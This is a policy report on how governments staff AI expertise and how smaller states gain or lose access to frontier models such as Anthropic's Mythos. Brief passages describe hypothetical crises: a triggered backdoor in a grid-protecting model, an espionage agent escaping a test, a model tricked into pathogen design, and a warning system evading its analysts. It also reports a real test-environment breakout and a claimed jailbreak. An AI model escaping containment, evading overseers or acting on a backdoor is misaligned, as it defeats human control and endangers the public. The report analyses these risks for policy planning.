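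The Tech Force is still large by past standards. The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* compares it with President Biden's AI Talent Surge, which hired about 250 people in a year, and with the US Digital Corps, which had 70 fellows in its 2024 class. However, the Trump administration pushed almost 20,000 technology workers out of government in 2025, about 40 for each Tech Force recruit at work by November. Many of them were not AI specialists, but some knew how their agencies' databases were set up and why.

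The recruits are also mostly engineers. A talented 24-year-old may be very good at connecting an agent to a database, but is less likely to know how to negotiate with a supplier or reorganise an office of 200 people. The programme was supposed to recruit experienced managers from companies, but in May only three or four were joining. The Justice Department has allowed them to keep their deferred pay from their employers, which worries ethics experts because these managers may help choose their employers' products.

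OPM is nevertheless extending the approach. In June the Pentagon started its own branch of the programme (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*). *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center* (Newhouse, 2026) reports a government-wide goal that at least a third of external hires should be early in their careers. The government badly needs younger staff, but it will also have to keep some of them. If a recruit needs six months to learn an agency's systems, a quarter of a two-year contract has gone before they are fully useful.

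### Seven crises and eight kinds of expert

Even a well-run Tech Force would be too slow in an emergency. The fullest study of this problem is *Building AI Surge Capacity* (November 2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which the Institute for Law & AI also publishes. It examines how quickly the US government could bring in outside experts during a crisis, and describes seven crises that could plausibly happen within two to five years.

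Two of them concern defence. In one, a public model pieces together unclassified facts and reveals gaps in the coverage of US spy satellites. In the other, a military warning system raises false alarms and gets around the analysts who are supposed to check them. Two are cyber crises. In one, a hostile state triggers a backdoor in a model that protects the power grid, and in the other, an espionage agent escapes from a test and spreads across the internet. The last three involve biological or chemical threats. Hackers publish the stolen weights of a model that is good at biological design, an attacker tricks a model into helping to create a new pathogen, and a drug company's agent designs a toxic chemical that could contaminate water supplies.

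The escape is the part of the study that most resembles a later real event. Unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, though they were much less dangerous than the study's fictional spy, which the government had designed to evade network defences.

The study sorts experts into eight types and lists the types each crisis would need. Counting how many lists each type appears on gives a rough order of priority.

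| Type of expertise | What these people do | Crises that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation and red-teaming | Find out what a model can do and investigate its failures | 7 |
| Foundational research and safety engineering | Work out why a model behaves as it does and how to control it | 6 |
| Multi-agent safety | Study how agents affect each other and prevent collusion | 4 |
| Engineering and hardware | Adjust a model, shut it down or monitor its compute | 4 |
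| Adversarial defence | Protect model weights and remove backdoors | 4 |
| Data integrity and forensics | Trace contaminated or secret data | 4 |
| Systems safety and risk governance | Compare security controls with official standards | 1 |
| Application security | Protect software built on a model from hijacking and misuse | 0 |

All seven crises in the study need evaluators. The count for application security is zero, yet hijacking is one of the most common dangers for a ministry that uses agents every day, so the study would make a poor general hiring plan. The counts also depend on which crises the researchers chose, and the researchers did not claim that all seven were equally likely.

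Few of these people worked for the government. CAISI, the government's AI standards body, had just over 20 staff at the time of the study. The Department of Homeland Security had hired about 50 people for an AI Corps in 2024, but some had already left. Nobody in government had a complete list of AI security specialists with clearances, so officials might not have known whom to call even within their own agencies.

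### How long it takes to borrow someone

The researchers compared the legal routes for bringing in outsiders and found that even the faster ones usually take three to six months.

| Route | Whom it can bring in | Usual wait | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, non-profits and publicly funded research centres | Three to six months, sometimes a year | Excludes companies |
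| Appointment as an expert or consultant | Anyone, including company staff | Varies; internal reviews can slow it | May not do the work of regular employees |
| Schedule A appointment | Depends on the category, but often anyone | Weeks or months | Government pays the full cost, on its own pay scale |
| Order under an existing contract | The contractor's staff | Weeks, or up to two months | Someone must have signed the contract beforehand |

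The first route is cheap for the government because the lending university can keep paying the salary, but it excludes companies, which employ most of the experts. The second route is open to company employees, who can stay on their employer's payroll if they work for the government without pay. An agency can't use the second route just to replace evaluators it has lost.

Security clearances can take even longer than hiring. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret one with access to the most sensitive intelligence can take from six months to more than a year. Non-citizens usually can't get either, which excludes many of the people who know most about AI, and past drug use disqualifies or discourages others. If an agency takes four months to hire an expert and only then starts a nine-month clearance, the expert arrives after 13 months. Doing both at once would cut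 the wait to nine months, which is still too long for a crisis that lasts a week.

The study makes a good case for borrowing experts instead of employing hundreds of them permanently. Specialists at frontier developers are more up to date, and keeping enough of them on the public payroll at competitive salaries would be very expensive. But borrowed experts can't do much without permanent staff. An evaluator on loan to a benefits ministry needs someone who can open the logs, explain what the agent was supposed to do and order a shutdown. The researchers accept that the government needs permanent specialists as well.

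### The strategic reserve

The study's most ambitious proposal is a reserve corps of experts who get their clearances in advance, train together and return to their usual jobs after a crisis. Seven months later, Trump adopted a similar idea in NSPM-11, giving OPM until 3 October 2026 to begin setting up an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of people from outside government, in coordination with the Department of Homeland Security.

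The clearest public sign of progress is a draft recruitment website, scout.gov, which OPM briefly published by accident on 1 December. *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (Wolfram, 2026) relays The Washington Sun's account of the draft, in which volunteers would keep their jobs and advise the Pentagon in emergencies on where advanced models are reliable and where they fail. Volunteers would have to be US citizens with clearances. OPM confirmed that the draft reflected Trump's order, but the agency was still working on the conflict-of-interest rules.

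Volunteers would probably become "special government employees", who may work up to 130 days a year under looser ethics rules. That is enough for most emergencies, but in a long crisis the government would need two volunteers to fill one full-time post, assuming 260 working days a year.

According to officials, volunteers would not advise on anything connected to their own employers. This rule is reasonable, but it excludes the best-informed people from many important crises. If an agent built on Claude misbehaved in a military network, the rule would exclude Anthropic's employees, who know Claude best. It would allow a volunteer from OpenAI to advise, even though OpenAI might gain if the Pentagon dropped its competitor. The government could ask the developer's engineers to explain the model and suggest repairs, and leave the decision to officials advised by people from universities or research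 institutes.

Employers may also refuse to release their staff. If the Pentagon calls up a bank's AI security specialist during a cyberattack, the bank may be under attack too. The surge study suggests giving reservists pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. This would help the volunteers, but the bank would still be without its specialist.

Small Wars Journal (2026) calls the reserve "novel and untested", and lists slow clearances, disputes over intellectual property and higher private-sector pay among the obstacles. Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists argued in The Washington Sun that a "band aid" of outside advisers is not enough. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* reports that CISA, the main US civilian cybersecurity agency, lost about a third of its staff in a year, just before Trump gave it new work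 on AI. Thirty excellent volunteers can't replace the hundreds of people who used to watch the networks every day. Horizon has an interest in stressing the shortage, because it was advertising its own fellowship for experts who want to move into government quickly, but the loss at CISA is real.

Trump also ordered a national security AI curriculum, due by the same October deadline. It should teach staff to use AI within the rules and keep them informed about what the best models can and can't do. For most offices this may matter more than the reserve, since the reserve only helps if staff recognize an emergency. The Pentagon already had a waiting list for training in June, so finding enough teachers will be harder than writing the courses.

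### Engineers from the developer

A government can avoid much of the delay by having an AI developer's engineers install and test the company's model. They know the model well, and the company pays them. Small Wars Journal describes an arrangement at the NSA in which Anthropic specialists with clearances help evaluate commercial frontier models and make them more secure. If this is accurate, it is striking, because the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, has labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

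The government loses some independence by accepting this help. An engineer from the developer has little reason to recommend a competitor's model or to point out that a cheaper one would do. The engineer also learns a lot about the agency's work, which gives the company an advantage when the contract comes up for renewal. An agency can reduce these risks by having its own staff run the final tests and by keeping the test cases secret from the developer. It should also insist that one of its own engineers work on every installation, so that someone at the agency still understands the system after the company's people leave.

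### How Britain built a team

Britain has shown that a government can build expertise fairly quickly. In April 2023 it announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million, and in June it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. At that point the responsible department had one full-time researcher working on frontier AI. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. It had more than 30 technical staff by May 2024 and more than 100 during 2025.

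The taskforce had to decide early on what its staff would work on. One idea was to build a "BritGPT", a large publicly funded model. A former member recalls in *Against Comparative Advantage* that the taskforce decided this was not a good use of taxpayers' money. Testing other developers' models needed far fewer staff and much less compute, and no company could do it as independently.

AISI paid above the civil service scale by adding a technical allowance to the normal salary. It advertised specialist jobs at £65,000 to £145,000, and at the top of that range the allowance made up more than half the total. The maximum was worth roughly $190,000, about the same as the best-paid Tech Force posts and far below what frontier developers pay, so money alone can't have won people over. AISI also offered a direct line to the prime minister's office, work that few other employers could offer, and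 colleagues with similar skills. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and many AI researchers already lived there, which gave Britain another advantage that is hard to copy.

In June 2023 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic promised Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. A government with one researcher could do little with such access. A year later AISI had enough staff to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and this kind of access made the institute more attractive to new recruits. But the access remained voluntary, so AISI depended on the goodwill of the companies whose models it tested.

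A hundred specialists at the top rate would cost £14.5 million a year in pay, which is very little for a large state. However, AISI's specialists mostly study what AI models can do and how to make them safer, and their skill did not prevent the incident in AISI's own tests in July 2026. A benefits ministry could learn how to test an agent from them, but it would still need its own engineers to connect the records.

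### When a whole team is five people

Estonia has about 1.4 million people, compared with Britain's 69 million, so an Estonian team in proportion to the 100 technical staff at Britain's AISI would have two members. But a small country's AI tax agent needs roughly the same tests and connections as a large country's.

Competitive salaries are also harder for smaller states to afford. Ten evaluators at $500,000 each, the median for software engineers at AI companies, would cost $5 million a year, or about 7 cents per resident in Britain and $3.60 in Estonia. Smaller states therefore tend to pay less, and some of their best people leave. Most people with AI doctorates in the United States were born abroad, according to the Institute for Law & AI, so part of America's strength in AI comes from people who left other countries.

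A small team also has nobody to spare. Suppose a state has one person for each of the five roles, and each has a 20 per cent chance of leaving in a given year. The chance that at least one role becomes empty is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 per cent

If a larger state has six people in each role, the chance of losing everyone in at least one role is about 0.03 per cent. The small state can improve its odds without hiring anyone by training each person to cover one colleague's job. A role is then empty only if both the person who does it and the person who covers it leave, and the chance that at least one of the five roles is empty falls to about 16 per cent. Good written records would also help, and agents can keep many of them up to date.

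These figures assume that people leave independently, but members of a small team often leave together. A company that hires the chief engineer may also offer jobs to two colleagues, or all five may leave because a new minister cancels their project. Cross-training is little help when several people leave at once, so a small state also needs people outside the ministry who know its systems.

After cyberattacks hit its government, banks and newspapers in 2007, Estonia created a volunteer cyber unit within the Estonian Defence League, a national defence organisation. Specialists from private companies keep their jobs, train together and can help the state in an emergency. The American reserve would work similarly, but the Estonians have had more than a decade to get to know each other and the systems they may have to defend.

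The unit's weakness is that it relies on a small country's limited supply of specialists. A volunteer may also have a day job protecting a bank, and in a serious attack the bank and the state could both need that person at once. Volunteers who know networks also can't necessarily tell whether a frontier model is hiding its capabilities.

Emigrants could fill part of this gap. An Estonian researcher at an American developer may still be a citizen, so Estonia could give that person a security clearance in advance and ask for two weeks' help a year. But the researcher might then advise on a purchase from their own employer. It would be safer to have emigrants teach and design tests, and let someone in the home country decide what to buy.

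## How smaller states gain and lose access to frontier models

A small state that has found its five specialists still needs a model for them to use, and money may not be enough to get one. In 2026 several governments that could easily afford the newest models had to wait for them. In June the US government barred all foreigners from using two of the best models for 18 days.

### The links between a ministry and a model

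Suppose Estonia's cybersecurity agency wants to use an AI agent to search the code of the national tax system for flaws. The agency needs a developer that will let it use a model, and often a cloud provider to run the model. The provider needs chips in a data centre, which may be in another country. The developer also has to obey its home government.

| Link | How it can stop the agency | How fast |
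|---|---|---|
| Developer | Doesn't offer the model, or closes the agency's account | At once |
| Cloud provider | Closes the account, or stops offering the model in Estonia | At once |
| Owner or maker of the chips | Gives scarce capacity to other customers, or doesn't deliver new chips | At once for rented chips; over months or years for chips that Estonia owns |
| Developer's home government | Orders any of the others to stop | Within hours |

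Using several cloud providers protects the agency less than it seems to. Anthropic offered its Mythos model directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a customer that had a dispute with one of them could switch to another. But all four companies are American, and the US government could cut off access through all of them with one order to Anthropic. If the agency ran an open-weight model on its own machines, it would depend on foreign suppliers only for new chips.

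### Who got Mythos first

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that later found the attack on HAWK. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

An attacker could use the same skill to break in, so Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access to 11 named partners, all based in the United States, including Apple, Google and the bank JPMorganChase. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Both groups were to find and repair flaws before criminals had a similar model.

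US government agencies also had access to Mythos. So did Britain's AISI, which published its tests of the model's performance in simulated cyberattacks, as Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have* (2026) noted. AISI already had the staff to run such tests, which probably helped it get access. Most other governments could only read the published results and install the fixes that Anthropic's partners produced. Germany's central bank warned in April that European governments needed to ask for Mythos to protect their banks, according to Tech Brew's *AI access becomes diplomatic currency*. Several American banks were already arranging access.

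Anthropic soon wanted to add about 70 organisations, for a total of roughly 120. The White House opposed this, as The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported. Officials worried about security and about whether Anthropic had enough compute to serve so many users, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "compute is not a constraint", as quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

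In May OpenAI offered European partners GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for vetted cybersecurity specialists, but Europeans still wanted Anthropic's Mythos. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that European Commission officials planned to go to San Francisco at the end of the month to ask for it. The Miami Herald's version of the report cited one unnamed person who said that any final decision "would likely require approval from the U.S. government".

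Quartz (2026) supports this account, citing a CNBC report that Anthropic itself treated clearance from Washington as a condition for giving foreign governments access. Neither account identifies a law that required such clearance in May. Anthropic may have been cautious because it was already fighting the Pentagon in court and the White House had opposed its last expansion. The effect on the Commission was much the same, because the company it was talking to would not decide alone.

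At the start of June the Commission seemed to have succeeded. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic had told the Commission that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, could join the programme. On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements first. Many supplied power, water, health care or communications, so a smaller state could gain some protection through a company it relied on, even if its own agencies had no access.

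### The order of 12 June

In early June Anthropic also released Fable 5 to the public. It was closely related to the new Mythos 5, but had extra safeguards and passed cybersecurity questions to an older, weaker model. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model.

The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, so Anthropic could not have complied just by blocking foreign internet addresses. It switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

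An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that another company claimed to have "jailbroken" Mythos, or bypassed its safeguards. The official said the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. Anthropic, however, said the demonstration it had reviewed involved Fable 5, which had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The government's letter did not describe its concern in detail, so outsiders could not judge which side was right.

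A ministry that used Fable 5 for office work could go back to an older Anthropic model or switch to another company's, and would get worse drafts for a few weeks. A cyber agency that was counting on Mythos 5 had no equal substitute from Anthropic, and it could not appeal to the company, which had not made the decision. Allies were not exempt, since the order applied to every foreign national. Nine days earlier, Chatham House had warned that siding with the United States or China would not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis.

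The Next Web (2026) reported that Brussels ended up negotiating with the White House. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, concluded that it is "never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). But a second American developer would have offered only partial protection. In the same month, at the US government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved, as Wingrove and Metz reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026).

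On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". About 100 organisations, all of them American, regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). That left out about half of the roughly 200 companies that had been using Mythos at the start of the month. On 30 June the department lifted the order completely, and the next day Fable 5 was available worldwide again.

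The EU lost an offer of access to Anthropic's Mythos before it had gained access. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) described the EU as having gained access in early June and lost it days later. But on 1 July the Commission confirmed that ENISA's invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). AISI, in contrast, was running Mythos 5 in its own tests by late July.

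### OpenAI's models for NATO

By autumn more of Washington's allies had strong cyber models. In October Anthropic opened a larger programme that security teams could apply to, with three levels of access. On 17 November OpenAI announced that it was giving NATO's core institutions access to its advanced cybersecurity models through Daybreak, its programme for vetted defenders (*Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*). France's cyber agency, national agencies in Germany and Poland, and Ukraine's digital ministry also use Daybreak, according to *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026).

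NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month. This is probably a peak, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not specify the period. The figure does not measure how much work the models completed, because it includes everything they read, and an agent may read the same file many times.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions run, and all four now have fixes. ENISA and CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, also used several companies' models to review 27 software projects. The software's maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95 per cent of them, a rate high enough to be very useful to a small team.

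OpenAI also helped participants in a NATO exercise build and deploy their own AI agents (Tucker, *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*, 2026). NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn held the exercise, Crossed Swords, from 2 to 6 November to train people in offensive cyber operations (Kovacs, *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*, 2026).

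For a country like Estonia, this kind of help may be worth as much as the model. People who know the model well can teach Estonian specialists how to build an agent, and the specialists can take that skill home. However, they will learn on OpenAI's tools, and NATO's access still depends on an American company and the US government. NATO's agency seems aware of this dependence. Its general manager, Dylan Browne, said that studying how NATO uses tokens would help it "evaluate competing solutions".

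### Leicht's case that access will stay selective

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued in *Cut Off* that the restrictions on Mythos were the start of a trend. He appears to have written it before the June order.

The first reason developers limit access is security. A developer that fears misuse will give a dangerous model to trusted defenders before other customers. It also has to worry about distillation, in which competitors train their own models on its model's outputs. Leicht thinks a developer can't recover its research costs if competitors copy each model within six months, so he expects stricter identity checks and more limits on foreign customers, whether or not governments demand them.

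Limited compute is a second reason smaller states could lose access to frontier models. Each new user takes up chips that could serve someone else, whereas another copy of a Microsoft program costs the company almost nothing, so it has good reason to sell to small countries. If compute is scarce, a developer can fill its data centres without customers in a small country such as Estonia, and the US government may want American companies served first.

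The third is American leverage. Leicht expects that once officials have the power to hold back a model for security reasons, they will also use that power in other disputes, for example by making access depend on a trade deal.

In the future he describes, a new model goes first to US security agencies, then to trusted American defenders and perhaps a few foreign ones, and then to companies that pass demanding checks. Everyone else gets limited products such as chatbots. By the time they can use the model freely, its successor is already being released in the same order.

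Events since then best support the security argument. The sequence in which people got Mythos closely matches his queue, and Anthropic and OpenAI still vet users of their strongest cyber models. But restrictions on general models have been much shorter. Fable 5 was back worldwide in less than three weeks. The cut-off had hurt a large American company and its American customers as well as foreigners, which gave Anthropic and Washington a strong reason to end it quickly. They would have had less reason to hurry if the order had stopped only foreign governments from using Mythos.

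A shortage of compute is a weak reason not to serve a small state's cyber agency, because a developer that wants to do so can easily find the chips. NATO's peak of 300 billion tokens a month is about 10 billion a day. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 alone was producing 19 trillion a day in 2025, about 1,900 times as much.

For a whole economy it is much stronger. Suppose each of Estonia's roughly 700,000 workers used an agent that processed a million tokens a day. At $25 per million, the lower of the two prices Anthropic set for Mythos Preview, the bill would be $17.5 million a day, or about $4.4 billion over 250 working days. That is close to a tenth of Estonia's economic output. If the price of that level of ability fell 13-fold in a year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate, the same use would cost about $340 million. But Estonia would then be using a year-old model, and Leicht points out that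 its successor may be no cheaper.

There is less evidence for the leverage argument. The June order showed that Washington can restrict access, but the conditions for lifting it, which DW reported from a letter seen by Reuters, were promises by Anthropic to deal with security risks and cooperate with the government, not concessions from the EU or Canada. Using access as a bargaining chip would also hurt Washington, since every threat gives allies another reason to look for other suppliers. Even so, a finance minister planning for the next ten years would be unwise to assume that no president will try it.

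Open-weight models limit how long a state can be excluded from frontier capabilities. Leicht puts developers such as China's DeepSeek six to nine months behind the frontier. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. If one of these companies publishes its model's weights, every state with enough chips can use the model. But criminals can download it the same day, so a state that relies on open-weight models for cyber defence gets no head start over them.

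### What a head start is worth

A head start gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good model. Let *d* be the month when a state gets the model, *r* the number of months it needs to find and repair its serious flaws, and *a* the month when attackers get a comparable model. The number of months for which the state is exposed is

max(0, *d* + *r* − *a*)

Anthropic's June estimate puts *a* somewhere between 8 and 14 months after the April release. The table assumes 10.

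| State | Gets the model in month | Months needed for repairs | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early access, average team | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Late access, average team | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Late access, fast team | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Early access, slow team | 0 | 14 | 4 |

The average team could get the model up to four months late without being exposed. After that, each month of delay adds a month of exposure. The slow team can't repair flaws as fast as the model finds them, so it is exposed for longer than the average team that got the model seven months later.

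By early June, Anthropic's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, an average of about 200 each. Anthropic said the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and repairing flaws. A team that repairs four a week would need almost a year to repair 200. Mythos can also write repairs, but people still have to check them.

The deadline is less sharp than the formula implies. Attackers get good models at different times, and Google reported in May that a criminal group had already used AI to find a flaw in widely used software. A sensible team also fixes the most dangerous flaws first, so it may remove most of its risk well before it finishes.

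A state without the model still benefits from others' access to it. When Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, Estonia can install the update for free. But Estonia has to install it quickly, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to work out what the flaw was. For widely used software, installing updates within days may protect a small state better than early access to a model.

Early access is most valuable for software that nobody else is likely to check. No American company will search the code of Estonia's tax system, and Estonia may not want to show it to one. Software from regional suppliers may also get less attention. Poland's cyber response team, CERT Polska, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in software from MikroTik, a Latvian network equipment maker. The team checked the findings on real devices, MikroTik released fixes, and the team confirmed that the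 fixes stopped the attacks it had seen. Some of the fixes came too late for users who had already been attacked.

Other governments may also use early access to a model to attack. Leicht points out that an intelligence agency with a store of secret software flaws would want to know which ones a new model can find, so that the agency can exploit them before everyone installs the patches. A small state that gets the model months later has to hope that its allies report the flaws they find.

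### Does EU law give a right to use a model?

The EU is the only group of smaller states that can threaten a frontier developer with large fines. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand access to the most capable ones to evaluate them, and can fine a company that refuses up to 3 per cent of its global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

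The Commission may use this power to check that a model's developer is following the rules or to investigate a serious risk, but the power does not give European governments a right to use the model for their own work. An evaluation might warn the Commission's experts that a model can break into a common type of bank software. They could not then use the Act to have the model search the code of every bank in Europe, or to supply ENISA with tokens for the next year.

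The Act also works best on models that companies already sell in the EU. If a developer keeps a new model in the United States, the Commission has a much weaker basis for demanding to see it, even though European agencies most want to examine such models early.

If the US government repeated the June order, a developer would have to break American law or face a European fine. It would almost certainly obey the American order, because most of its staff and data centres are in the United States. The Commission could then fine the company or restrict its products in Europe. But a fine would not restore access to the model, and a restriction could cut European ministries off from the older models they were still using.

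## Whether smaller states should buy, share or build

European law can't restore a model that Washington has withdrawn, so governments in Europe and elsewhere need other protection. In a paper on national control of AI, Chatham House calls their countries middle powers. They can't compete with the United States and China in AI, but they want a say in how the world develops and uses it. Germany, Japan and Canada are rich middle powers, while Estonia has the same problem and far less money.

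Smaller states can buy access from several developers, or offer sites and electricity for data centres in return for guaranteed access. They can also run weaker models that they control, or build a frontier model together.

| Strategy | Cost | Delay | What the state gets | What it still doesn't control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy from several developers | Millions of dollars for one agency, billions for a whole economy | Weeks or months | The best models on sale to foreigners | Export decisions by the developers' governments |
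| Host data centres for access | Land, electricity and grid connections | Years to build, though access can start earlier | The best models, with a promise of supply | The same export decisions |
| Run open-weight or domestic models | Little for an existing model, tens of millions to billions for a new one | Days for an existing model, a year or more for a new one | Models some months behind the frontier | Supplies of chips, and other developers' next releases |
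| Build a frontier model jointly | About $500 billion | At least two years | A frontier model, if the project succeeds | Supplies of chips, and whether partners stay |

### Buying from several developers

The case for buying is that nearly every other country would waste years and a lot of money trying to build a frontier model. Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that governments should sign national agreements with several developers. The agreements would set out what the government gets and the minimum terms for the country's companies. A ministry with an ordinary subscription has little protection, since the developer can change the price or withdraw the model.

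Leicht describes three risks of importing AI. A developer might raise its prices like a software company, restrict supply like the oil exporters' group OPEC, or cut a country off as Russia might. A state can deal with price rises by using software that works with any company's model, and with restricted supply by using data centres in several countries. It needs secure machines of its own to withstand a cut-off, along with a fallback model from a dependable ally, such as one made by France's Mistral.

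Having several American suppliers doesn't help if Washington bars them all from serving foreigners. If Estonia's tax office already had three American suppliers, a contract with the French company Mistral would be worth more than one with a fourth, even though Mistral's models are weaker.

A state can also try to influence the American rules. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian think tank, says Australia had to wait two months for Mythos Preview. It wants the US either to give trusted allies priority or to let national security agencies and vetted defenders use models that others can't. It also wants independent experts to check claims that someone has bypassed a model's safeguards. This diplomacy costs little, and it would help most in cyber defence, where delay does the most harm. But it depends on Washington keeping to a system, and the Centre quotes Dean Ball, a former adviser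 on Trump's AI strategy, who expects American licensing of models to be "informal, with no consistent rules".

### Offering land and electricity for access

AI developers need electricity, so a country with power to spare can offer them a site, a grid connection and quick permits, and ask for a guaranteed share of their services in return. The UAE is the best-known example. It was the first foreign partner in Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme, and Chatham House says the country used its money, energy and location to obtain access to advanced models. Leicht notes that most Stargate deals are limited in scope and could not supply a whole economy.

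Few small states can offer much electricity for data centres. A one-gigawatt data centre running all year uses about 8.8 terawatt-hours, roughly as much as Estonia uses. Norway, Canada and Australia are better placed to host them. A data centre may also become a military target for an enemy, much as an airfield would. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, cite Iran's use of drones against data centres.

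Whether a state can enforce the guarantee depends on who breaks it. Suppose Norway lets an American developer build a one-gigawatt data centre, and the contract gives Norway 5 per cent of its capacity to run the developer's newest model. If the developer gives that capacity to a richer customer, Norway can claim damages and, if the contract allows, reduce the electricity supply until the developer restores the capacity. A company with tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips in Norway would probably comply.

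An order like the one of 12 June is different, because the developer would break American law if it kept its promise. Commercial contracts often excuse a company from obligations that the law forbids it to meet. Even if this one didn't, Norway would receive money but not the model. Cutting off the electricity would put pressure on the company, but it couldn't lawfully give in. Norway might seize the building and run an open-weight model on the chips, but it would lose the frontier model and probably all future investment of this kind.

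Norway would be safer with a copy of the model's weights on machines it controlled. But the US government could forbid the developer to send the weights abroad, and Norway would still need the next version.

An agreement with the US government would address the problem more directly. Chatham House advises states to specify the conditions under which either side may suspend access. Norway could ask for notice, evidence of the danger and an exemption for its cyber agency. These terms might restrain officials who want to keep an ally's trust, but Norway would have no practical way to force a president to respect them. The technology agreement between Britain and the United States, which Leicht thought was closest to the right kind of deal, has stalled.

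The June order covered only Anthropic's models, so it did not test the UAE's arrangement with OpenAI. But it made no exception for countries that host American data centres. An access deal therefore protects a host country well if the developer changes its plans, but much less well if the developer's government intervenes. A host can improve its position by demanding access from the day of signing and by supplying electricity in stages, so that it always has something left to withhold.

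### Trading on scarce inputs

Some countries have companies that are harder to replace than a supply of electricity. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC is the largest company making chips to other firms' designs. Chatham House recommends that a middle power look for one or two such strengths, invest heavily in them and exchange them for long-term access to models. It also wants governments to be able to block foreign takeovers, and regards Google's purchase of Britain's DeepMind in 2014, for more than $500 million, as a major strategic loss.

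This kind of leverage works slowly. Stopping ASML's deliveries would delay new chip factories, but existing factories and data centres would keep running. The United States, by contrast, can withdraw a model within hours. *Against Comparative Advantage* adds that a country can use a scarce input as a threat only if it can endure American retaliation in other areas, and few can. American export rules also cover some chip-making equipment produced abroad with American technology, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

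Brookings argues that these countries should not use their inputs as threats at all. Mutual dependence already gives both sides a reason for restraint, and a threat could start the confrontation a middle power wants to avoid. This is sensible advice for most disputes, though the restraint exists only because Washington knows what it would lose in a break.

Smaller states may gain new strengths as AI improves. Leicht told the podcast host Tom Reed in June that countries should ask what will stay scarce if intelligence becomes abundant. An agent may design a medicine, but someone still has to test it on patients and build the plant that makes it. Brookings sees an opening in AI for hospitals, power grids and railways, where buyers care which country's law governs the system. Specialising does not end dependence on foreign suppliers, however. Japan's Noetra is building models for robots and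 industry, but it still plans to use about 27,500 chips from the American company Nvidia.

### Running models below the frontier

Any state with enough chips can run an open-weight model today, and nobody can take its copy away. Leicht estimated that these models were six to nine months behind the frontier. The lag hardly matters for drafting letters or sorting benefit claims, but in cyber defence, an attacker with a newer model could find flaws that the state's own model misses.

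The lag grows if developers stop releasing open models. If a state's copy is eight months behind when the last open release appears, it will be 20 months behind a year later unless the state's own engineers can improve it. Developers could stop for commercial reasons, because a company that gives away a model which cost billions has trouble earning the money back. *Against Comparative Advantage* reports that Alibaba kept two recent models in its popular Qwen series closed. Meta kept its Muse Spark model closed partly because the model had crossed internal safety thresholds.

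According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026), Chinese models recently accounted for 50 to 60 per cent of new adoption of open models, and American ones for 25 to 30 per cent. A Chinese developer can't switch off a copy of its model running in Tallinn, but it can stop supplying new versions. It could also have hidden a backdoor in the model, and no test can yet rule that out. Even on isolated machines, a backdoored agent could damage records it has permission to change.

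A state can use Chinese models for work where sabotage would do little harm and another country's models for the rest. Ukraine based its national language model on Google's open-weight Gemma.

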